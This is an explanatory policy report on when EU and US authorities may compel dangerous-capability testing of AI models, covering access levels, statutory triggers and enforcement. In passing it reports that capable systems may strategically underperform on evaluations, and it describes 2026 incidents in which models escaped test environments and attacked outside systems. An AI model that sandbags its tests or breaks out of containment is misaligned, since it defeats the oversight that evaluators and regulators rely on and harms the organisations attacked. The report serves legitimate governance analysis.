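# Thresholds before mandatory government testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities

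## What is a compelled test of an AI model, and why might a showing come first?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an artificial intelligence model can do things that would enable severe harm, such as attacking computer networks, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or acting outside human control. The models are general-purpose systems like OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, and their makers learn what a new one can do largely by trying it. Developers run these tests themselves before release, and several also let outside specialists and government institutes run some under negotiated agreements.

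A compelled test is an examination of an AI model, run by or for someone other than its developer, that the law requires the developer to allow. A legislature that creates the power to compel tests must also decide when an authority may use it. The threshold is what must be true, or what someone must show, before the test can go ahead. It could be as low as the model being very large, or as high as evidence presented to a judge that the particular model is dangerous.

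### What testers do

The simplest format is a task suite, a fixed set of problems such as questions about a laboratory procedure that keeps failing, or programs with a known security flaw to exploit. Testers score the answers and compare them with those of human experts or earlier models. Task suites are easy to repeat, but they measure only the abilities their problems test. In expert red-teaming, specialists such as biologists or professional hackers spend hours or days trying to get harmful help from the model, following up on promising answers. For cyberattacks, testers can also build a closed simulation of an organisation's computer network, give the model tools to act in it, and record how far an intrusion gets.

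A success in any of these formats shows that the model has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model may have learned in training to refuse, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have prompted it poorly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside testers often get too little access, information and time to rule these explanations out, and so miss dangerous capabilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that more capable systems may strategically perform below their ability.

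### How much access a test needs

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. "Safety classifiers" are separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

| Level | What the tester can do | What it adds | What it exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; in fuller versions, query a model without refusal training or with the classifiers off | Finds dangerous abilities before release and helps tell a refusal from an inability | Little of the design, though a model without safeguards is itself a hazard |
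| Grey-box | See the probability the model gives each possible next word, observe some internal activity, retrain the model on the tester's own data | Tighter estimates, and abilities that queries alone miss | Details of the architecture, and working ways around the safeguards |
| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal states, use the signals that steer its training, inspect the classifiers directly | The most accurate results | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model, even its weights |

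Testing a version without refusal training, which the field calls a "helpful-only" model, counts here as the lowest level of access because the tester still only enters prompts and reads the answers. Such a model nonetheless raises much more concern about misuse than an ordinary chatbot does. White-box access need not involve handing over a copy of the model, since the weights can stay on the developer's servers while the tester works through a controlled interface or on the premises. An authority might separately want the source code, the program text used to build and run the model.

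Testers also need information and time. It helps to know what the training data contained, what the company's own tests found and which safeguards are switched on. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. They write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run failed tests.

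A compelled test can range from a week of queries to a month of examining the model's internals. A single threshold for that whole range will probably be too strict for lighter tests or too lax for heavier ones.

### Testing, disclosure, auditing and approval

Debates about AI regulation often run together four legal powers that have quite different effects.

A demand for documents obtains what the developer already knows, such as its test results, safety plans and records of incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 takes this approach by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anyone reading these documents depends on the quality of the developer's own tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveal whether the company softened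 or withheld bad findings. A legal demand can obtain more detail than a public report provides, but it can't obtain results from tests that nobody ran.

A compelled test produces new evidence, and someone other than the developer chooses the questions. The clearest American proposal is the draft SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

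The law can instead require the developer to test its own models or hire an auditor. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, covers the company as well as its models. The auditor has access to confidential material, checks the company's claims, and examines its security, decision-making and internal use of AI. But the company usually pays, and Sexton (2026) warns in *Check Before Launch* that private verifiers paid by the laboratories could become rubber stamps. An audit is harder to distinguish from a compelled test when a statute lets the auditor examine the model even if the developer objects to the scope. The distinction then depends on who controls the examination and whom the examiner works for.

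An approval rule forbids release until an authority agrees to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system of this kind. An authority may test a model without having the power to block its release, or block a model that it never properly tested. Some proposals combine testing and approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would have developers give the National Security Agency access before release, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

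When every model in a class needs approval, the developer has to go to the authority, so there is little to dispute about what the authority must show before testing. That question matters most when a model can lawfully be on the market, or in use inside the company, and an official wants to examine it anyway.

### What a test costs

The most obvious burden on the developer is delay. Companies release frontier models, the most capable ones, months apart, so waiting several weeks takes up a significant part of the time a model is ahead of its rivals. Delay can also undermine the test. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release, in which case the tester has examined a different version from the one released.

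Testing requires staff to build the secure connection, supervise the testers and answer their questions, and the employees with the right experience may have no time to spare.

Testing also gives the tester sensitive information. Grey-box access reveals probabilities from which a skilled person can work out facts about a model's size and architecture that the company treats as trade secrets. Evaluators who work with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. White-box access adds the risk that the model itself is stolen. A leaked list of ways around the safeguards would also help the people the test is meant to guard against.

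Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain these risks, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester does, non-disclosure agreements and rooms on the company's premises. They also infer that the benefits of outside assessment might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often accept it when no law requires it. This inference is weaker for compelled tests, since a company under an order may not have had the say in the tester, scope and date that a volunteer has. Still, Brundage and colleagues report that testing before release by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

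The public can lose too, if officials misuse the power. The closest example is an export-control directive rather than a compelled test. The US government issued it on 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's model Fable 5, in effect suspending access to the model worldwide. By Sexton's account, the order followed no systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's guardrails and told administration officials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in capability, was treated very differently. The administration later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining why. CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

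Concern about the centre's independence has grown since. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A fuller Spanish version, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, adds that critics fear someone could alter or suppress the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. A government could also use testing to harass a company it dislikes or to declare a favoured company's models safe. Even an honest test can give false reassurance if it is rushed.

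### Two kinds of threshold

A health inspector can enter a restaurant kitchen without any reason to think it is dirty, because the law opens businesses that serve food to the public to inspection. This is a category trigger, a threshold that a person, business or product meets by belonging to a defined class. For AI models, legislators usually define the class by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which they treat as a rough proxy for capability. They can also define it by cost and revenue. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

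Police who want to search a house ordinarily need a warrant, and to get one they must give a judge reason to believe that evidence of a crime is inside. In a case-specific showing like this, someone must offer evidence about the particular model, developer or person before the intrusion takes place. Anthropic's draft federal bill contains a demanding one. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

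Both of these AI examples concern stopping a model. Testing it is a smaller intrusion, and a legislature could reasonably ask for less beforehand.

A category trigger treats like companies alike, which matters a good deal after the Fable 5 affair. But harmless members of the category bear the same burden as dangerous ones, and the category may not match the danger well. Brundage and colleagues therefore define frontier AI by capability, which tracks risk more directly than computing power or spending does. A case-specific showing spares developers whom nobody has grounds to suspect, but it leaves more to the choices of officials and informants. The report that prompted the Fable 5 directive, for instance, was evidence about a particular model.

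A showing also requires evidence, and incidents, whistleblowers, a company's own records and experiments on the public product can all supply some. Brundage and colleagues expect outside information to become less adequate over time. Developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, and they already withhold details of some threats to avoid instructing criminals.

The best evidence that a model is dangerous often comes from testing it. If an authority must show danger before it can require a test, it may never reach the models that most need examining, because nobody outside the company has seen what they can do. Without that requirement, however, it could impose the burden of a test on any developer it chose, including those whose models are harmless.

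### The position in December 2026

The European Union can compel tests because its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine a developer that refuses access.

The US federal framework is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers offer the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before other trusted partners receive it, and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is less voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as in effect formalising what the administration already does, and after the Fable 5 directive a developer has reason to hesitate before declining.

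Signatories of a White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. This commitment does not give any authority the right to test their models.

Several bills in Congress would make testing or outside verification compulsory. Their prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. However, the president opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

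## What must the European Commission establish before it tests a model?

The European Commission can test one of the largest AI models without evidence that the model is dangerous. It must first place the model in the AI Act's stricter class, explain why it wants access and consult the member states. If it is instead checking whether a developer has obeyed the Act, it must first ask for information and find the answers insufficient. Neither kind of test needs a judge's approval.

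The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which models are in the stricter class

Under the Act's official text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion arithmetic operations), before anyone examines what it can do. This makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as the technology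 changes.

Developers must report their own models within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, under Recital 112 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A developer can contest the classification, but it must then demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The first evidence about a model may therefore come from a developer arguing that it poses no such risk.

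"Systemic risk" is a category trigger rather than a finding about one model. The definition, which appears alongside the testing power in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes those capabilities from training compute, so a model can be in the class before anyone has identified a harm it could do.

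### Testing to check compliance

The European Commission's official text, *Article 92*, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. One is to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". This is an exhaustion requirement, meaning that less intrusive means must first have proved insufficient.

The less intrusive means is a formal request under Article 91 for documents and other information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the AI Office still can't tell from the reply whether the developer has complied, it can test the model.

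The Act does not define "insufficient". A refusal or an evasive answer surely qualifies. A harder case is a developer that answers every question in full, but whose own tests were too weak to show whether it complies. Those answers should also count as insufficient, because the purpose of this ground is to assess compliance and they don't make that possible. The text sets no minimum number of requests, and the better reading is that one inadequate set of answers is enough, though a developer might argue that the AI Office should ask a follow-up question before it asks for the model.

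The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, including those below 10^25 FLOP, but it is of little use for testing the smaller ones for dangerous capabilities. The law mainly requires their developers to have documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, which can be checked without having the model attack a simulated network. A dangerous-capability test would reveal much about compliance only for systemic-risk models, because only their developers must evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

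### Testing to investigate systemic risk

The AI Office can also test a systemic-risk model to investigate its systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, and its main tasks include warning the AI Office about such risks.

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. Suspicion is a much lower standard than proof, but the panel must still point to something about the particular model.

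The Commission can investigate a model without an alert from the scientific panel, because the Act says it may do so "in particular" after one. In legal drafting, those words introduce the leading example of a wider group, so an investigation that follows an alert is the typical case and others remain possible. If an alert were compulsory, officials would have to make a case-specific showing, and independent scientists would decide whether they had met it. The drafters used "where" when they wanted a strict condition, as in the compliance ground. They also let the Commission classify a model either on its own initiative or after an alert, which shows that they did not regard the panel's alert as a precondition for Commission action. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but does not make them the only trigger.

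A company could still argue that the example sets a standard, and that the Commission needs grounds about as strong as an alert when it acts alone. That argument has some force if the request cites only the model's size. But the company would find it hard to win outright, because the legislature could have required equivalent grounds and didn't.

Although alerts are optional, an alert from outside experts gives the Commission reasons that a developer can't easily dismiss as political. It can also lead the Commission to classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which allows the Commission to test that model for such risk.

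Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model can break into company networks. Before testing for compliance, it would ask for the developer's own cyber evaluations and conclude that they did not show whether the developer had assessed the risk properly. To test for systemic risk, it could start from the model's classification as one with systemic risk and explain why it was worried about network attacks. The Act does not expressly require it to request documents first in that case. The developer could object that documents would have answered the question with less burden, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. But it would be relying on a general principle rather than a condition in Article 92.

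### What the Commission must do before asking for access

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of test. National governments can object, but they cannot veto the test.

The request to the developer must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. In the systemic-risk ground, the duty to give reasons is the closest thing to a case-specific showing, because the AI Office has to tell the developer why it wants to test this particular model, and a court can later read those reasons. Article 92 does not set how strong the reasons must be. "The model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and we want to measure its cyber capability" might be enough for a routine evaluation by query, but a court may expect stronger reasons if the AI Office demands the weights.

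Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional, so a developer can't refuse a test because the Office didn't offer this dialogue first. Still, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025, as "a first tool of choice".

### How far the test can go

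Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the connections that let other software query a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August, requires this access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Access can range from ordinary queries to full white-box testing. It may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

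The Commission must state in its decision what it wants and by when. It may also set minimum speeds and volumes, which matters because a slow connection can ruin a test that needs thousands of queries. The developer may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The rule on logging is more contentious, because logs are among the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues rely on. The regulation lets the Commission require a developer to disable logs that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is reasonable, because a developer that sees the questions could train its model to pass. But the developer then loses one way of noticing that a tester, or someone who has stolen a tester's password, is copying something valuable. The Commission narrowed the rule slightly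 before adopting it. The draft in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* would have let it order developers to "disable and remove" logging, while the final text mentions only disabling.

The Commission may have outside experts run the test. It must check their ownership and management ties, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security protocols. A developer can object to an expert's independence or qualifications, but nobody has to stop work because of the objections. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria.

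The Commission needs no stronger grounds to demand a model's weights than to send the model questions for a week. The developer is protected by the requirement that access suit the purpose of the test. A company that received a demand for weights could argue that querying a version without refusal training would tell the testers what they need to know. This is a sensible way to limit tests, because the right level of access depends on what the testers are trying to find out. However, the Commission decides first what is appropriate, and the developer has to comply or go to court.

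### Where EU law asks for more

The Commission must meet stricter conditions to restrict a model than to examine one. National market surveillance authorities, which police AI products such as recruitment software, also face stricter conditions when they want source code. The table compares the thresholds, using the 2024 text of the Act for Articles 74, 79 and 93.

| Power | What must be true first | Must milder means have failed? |
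| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission tests a model for compliance (Article 92) | The AI Office can't assess compliance from the information it has | Yes |
| Commission tests a model for systemic risk (Article 92) | The model is in the systemic-risk class | Not expressly |
| Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) | A test has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk | The test comes first |
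| Commission orders interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3)) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage, and a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act | No |
| National authority evaluates an AI system (Article 79) | The authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk | No |
| National authority obtains a high-risk system's source code (Article 74(13)) | It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the rules | Yes |

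Interim measures are temporary orders that the Commission can issue before it opens formal proceedings, such as an order to keep a model off the market. A prima facie finding is one that the evidence supports at first sight, before a full investigation. The Commission can also test a model before opening proceedings, but a test for systemic risk requires neither urgency nor any sign that the developer broke a rule.

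The Act requires stronger evidence when the Commission wants the developer to change something than when it wants to test the model. This makes sense because the best evidence of danger often comes from the test itself. A test that finds no danger gives the Commission no concern on which to base a mitigation measure.

The Act's rules on access to source code are harder to explain. A national authority that wants the code of a high-risk recruitment tool must show that it needs the code, and that tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents are exhausted or insufficient. The Act does not expressly require the Commission to meet either condition before it asks for the source code of a systemic-risk model, although that code is probably worth far more. One justification is the size of the possible harm, and another is that a single office in Brussels can build better security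 and expertise than dozens of national authorities. Neither explains why the Act could not have included a short necessity test for the most sensitive material.

### The standard for competition inspections

EU competition law does require the Commission to have evidence about a particular company before it searches that company's offices in a cartel investigation. The Commission must have "sufficiently serious indicia", meaning concrete signs that justify suspecting the infringement it names. It does not have to prove the infringement, try written requests first, or show the company its indicia on the day of the search. If the company sues, an EU court checks whether the Commission had the indicia when it ordered the inspection.

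The French supermarket group Casino brought such a case after an inspection in 2017. The Commission suspected Casino and a rival, Intermarché, of exchanging commercial information. In 2020 the General Court applied the threshold to each of the Commission's suspicions separately and annulled part of the inspection decision, because the Commission had too little evidence for one of them. In *Casino v Commission* (C-690/20 P), the Court of Justice annulled the rest in March 2023. The Commission had relied on interviews with suppliers, which did not count as evidence because its officials had not recorded them properly.

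Developers may argue that the same standard should apply to AI tests. The EU courts derive that standard from a general principle that protects people and companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities. Access to a model's weights can be at least as intrusive as a search of an office. The comparison is strongest for compliance tests, where the Commission is also looking for a possible breach, but the Act already sets its own threshold for those tests, which is that the Commission's information is insufficient.

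The comparison with cartel inspections is weaker for systemic-risk tests. A cartel inspection requires suspected wrongdoing, but the legislature placed systemic-risk models under continuing supervision because of what they might do, even if their developers have done nothing wrong. A court would more likely ask whether the Commission's reasons were genuine and the access proportionate than whether the Commission already had signs of danger. If so, the Commission has to show less to test a systemic-risk model than an injured person has to show to obtain disclosure under the revised Product Liability Directive, which requires a plausible claim.

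### Who can review a request, and when

A developer that thinks a request is unlawful can go to court, but the deadline for giving access may pass before the court rules. Under the implementing regulation, an access request is a formal decision. Under the EU treaties, the addressee of a binding decision normally has two months to ask the General Court to annul it, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Going to court does not suspend the decision, so the developer would have to persuade the court to order a suspension, usually by showing that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The obvious argument would be that it could lose trade secrets.

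The other route is to refuse access and contest the fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, up from 14 in the draft. The developer cannot see the Commission's file until this stage, so it must decide whether to comply with the request knowing the stated reasons but not the evidence behind them. The Commission itself considers the reply. An independent court reviews the fine only if the developer sues, but it can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

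A developer is unlikely to avoid a fine by stalling, because a request for access restarts the five-year time limit on fines, and the limit stops running while the decision is before the EU courts. But a court that annuls a request after the test can't undo what the testers learned. Review must happen before access to protect secrets, and the European system leaves it to the developer to ask for that.

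### Models that are still in development

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If read literally, this means the Commission cannot use Article 92 to test many of the most worrying models until their developers release them.

Incidents in summer 2026 made this a practical problem. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute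 the Act's scope.

The Commission's answer seems to depend on the effects of a model's escape. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. This is a bold reading, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and an escaped model has not obviously been sold or supplied to anyone.

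A narrower argument is based on the developer's duties. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* cites Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would let the Commission investigate how a company with models on the market manages its risks, but it would not clearly let the Commission test the unreleased model.

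A developer may have to tell the AI Office about a model while still training it, so the Commission can know that a very large model exists well before it has clear authority to examine it. According to the official, the Commission would have to wait until the model was released or an escape reached the European market. If a company intends to keep a model for its own use, the exclusion may matter more than any of the thresholds in Article 92.

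### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal information requests within weeks of gaining its powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is probably wrong. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, and the other covered copyright and summaries of training data.

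Reports also differ on how many companies received questions. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, while Borak gives more than 30 in all. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, supports the lower total. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she says the safety questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. She confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

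The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific requests in October. The scientific panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. KultureGeek reports that the companies replied on 24 November.

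Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson did not confirm this, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. An access request under Article 92 is a separate step, so this indicates that the Commission had not yet demanded to test either company's models. The Commission also did not mention a qualified alert in its account of the panel's November meeting.

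The legal thresholds are probably not holding the Commission back from testing models already on the market. The breaches would give it reasons for a systemic-risk investigation, and the AI Office can use the replies to decide whether its information is insufficient. It may prefer to finish reading them first. The Commission is also still building the means to test. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was working on its own secure environments for examining advanced models, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models.

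Staffing may be a tighter limit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few safety staff, the Office can't examine every systemic-risk model closely, so it will have to choose which to test first, with little guidance from the Act.

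## What would set off mandatory testing in the United States?

The US government has experienced testers but no statute that clearly lets it test a model against the developer's wishes. Two bills in Congress would create that power. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover any model trained with enough computation, and the American AI Security Act would cover powerful models awaiting release. Neither would require the government to show that a model is dangerous. Meanwhile, officials have relied on a voluntary programme and, in June 2026, on an export-control letter that took two models off the market.

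### The voluntary programme

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold rather than a compute threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the programme.

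This trigger probably tracks danger more closely than a compute figure, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it meets the trigger. That works in a voluntary programme, because the developer submits the model for testing. A compulsory programme would need a separate rule requiring developers to submit models for that first test. Classification also means a developer can't work out where the threshold is unless officials share their assessment.

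The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of power grids. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

The order also bars officials from reading its section on frontier models as authorising a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because officials keep their powers under other laws and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department restricted two models under export-control law.

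The order does not penalise developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the programme will have gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also points out that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers a target.

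### A compulsory test without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), in September 2025. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these systems would have to join a Department of Energy evaluation programme and, on request, supply materials "necessary to carry out the program", which may include the code, training data, model weights and details of the architecture.

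The only limit on what the department can demand is that it must be "necessary" for the programme, and the department does not have to suspect that the model is dangerous. The programme would study weapons and loss of control, as well as how likely a system is to erode civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labour markets, so the department could justify almost any request.

The bill does not require the department to show grounds for suspecting a particular model before testing it. This fits the bill's purpose, which is to give Congress data for deciding how to regulate. If the department tested only the models it already suspected, it would learn little about the others, and Congress would get unrepresentative data.

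Under the bill, a developer that refused to take part in testing, or deployed a model without doing so, would pay at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The ban on deployment is probably a greater threat to a large company, because the company could not make money from a model it cannot sell.

That ban depends on whether a developer takes part in testing, not on the result. The department would report the risks it found and recommend safeguards, but the developer would not have to adopt them. This bill would not stop a company from releasing a model that the government had found could help build a weapon. The test also has no pass mark, so officials could not fail a model because they disliked the company.

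The tests could still delay a model's release, because the bill does not define participation or give the department a deadline for finishing them. A developer that has handed over everything requested seems to have complied, even if testing continues. But the department might argue that participation includes waiting for the results, or it might keep asking for more material. A deadline would remove most of this problem.

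S. 2938 covers more of the development process than the EU's AI Act does. The ban does not cover internal use, because "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. But the duty to participate applies to developers generally, and the definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run. A company could argue that a system counts only once it "was trained" above the threshold, or that a model it keeps for itself is not for use in commerce. Those arguments might delay a test of an unfinished model, but they look weaker for a finished model that the company uses to build its products.

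The bill provides for classified testing but has no specific rules for protecting the weights and data that developers hand over, though general federal trade secret law would still apply. It would make testing compulsory, yet it sets out fewer safeguards for developers' property than Trump's voluntary order. It also lets the department demand weights on the same terms as less sensitive documents.

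Updating the trigger would also be difficult. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend its own threshold. Requiring congressional approval gives developers more certainty and guards against an official quietly widening the definition, but the compute figure could go out of date. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

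### Review before release

The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would apply when a developer plans to release a model. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models". Developers would have to give the NSA access to such a model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

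The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. If it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model. Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice.

This default protects companies from the open-ended delay that S. 2938 allows, and it gives the NSA a reason to hurry. It also means an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through unexamined. A developer might gain by answering questions slowly, unless the regulations pause the deadline until the testers have full access.

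The test results matter more here than under S. 2938, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. The NSA would need no evidence of danger to begin testing. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about how much evidence the NSA needs to make a recommendation, and who can overrule it, than about the threshold for testing.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason to involve an intelligence agency in tests for weapons knowledge, much of which is secret. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so companies may reasonably fear that it would use an unreleased model in its own operations as well as test it for dangers.

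### Standards and private auditors

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies on disclosure and auditing instead of mandatory government testing. Developers would publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and private firms overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would occur twice a year. In return, developers would get a three-year suspension of state laws regulating AI models.

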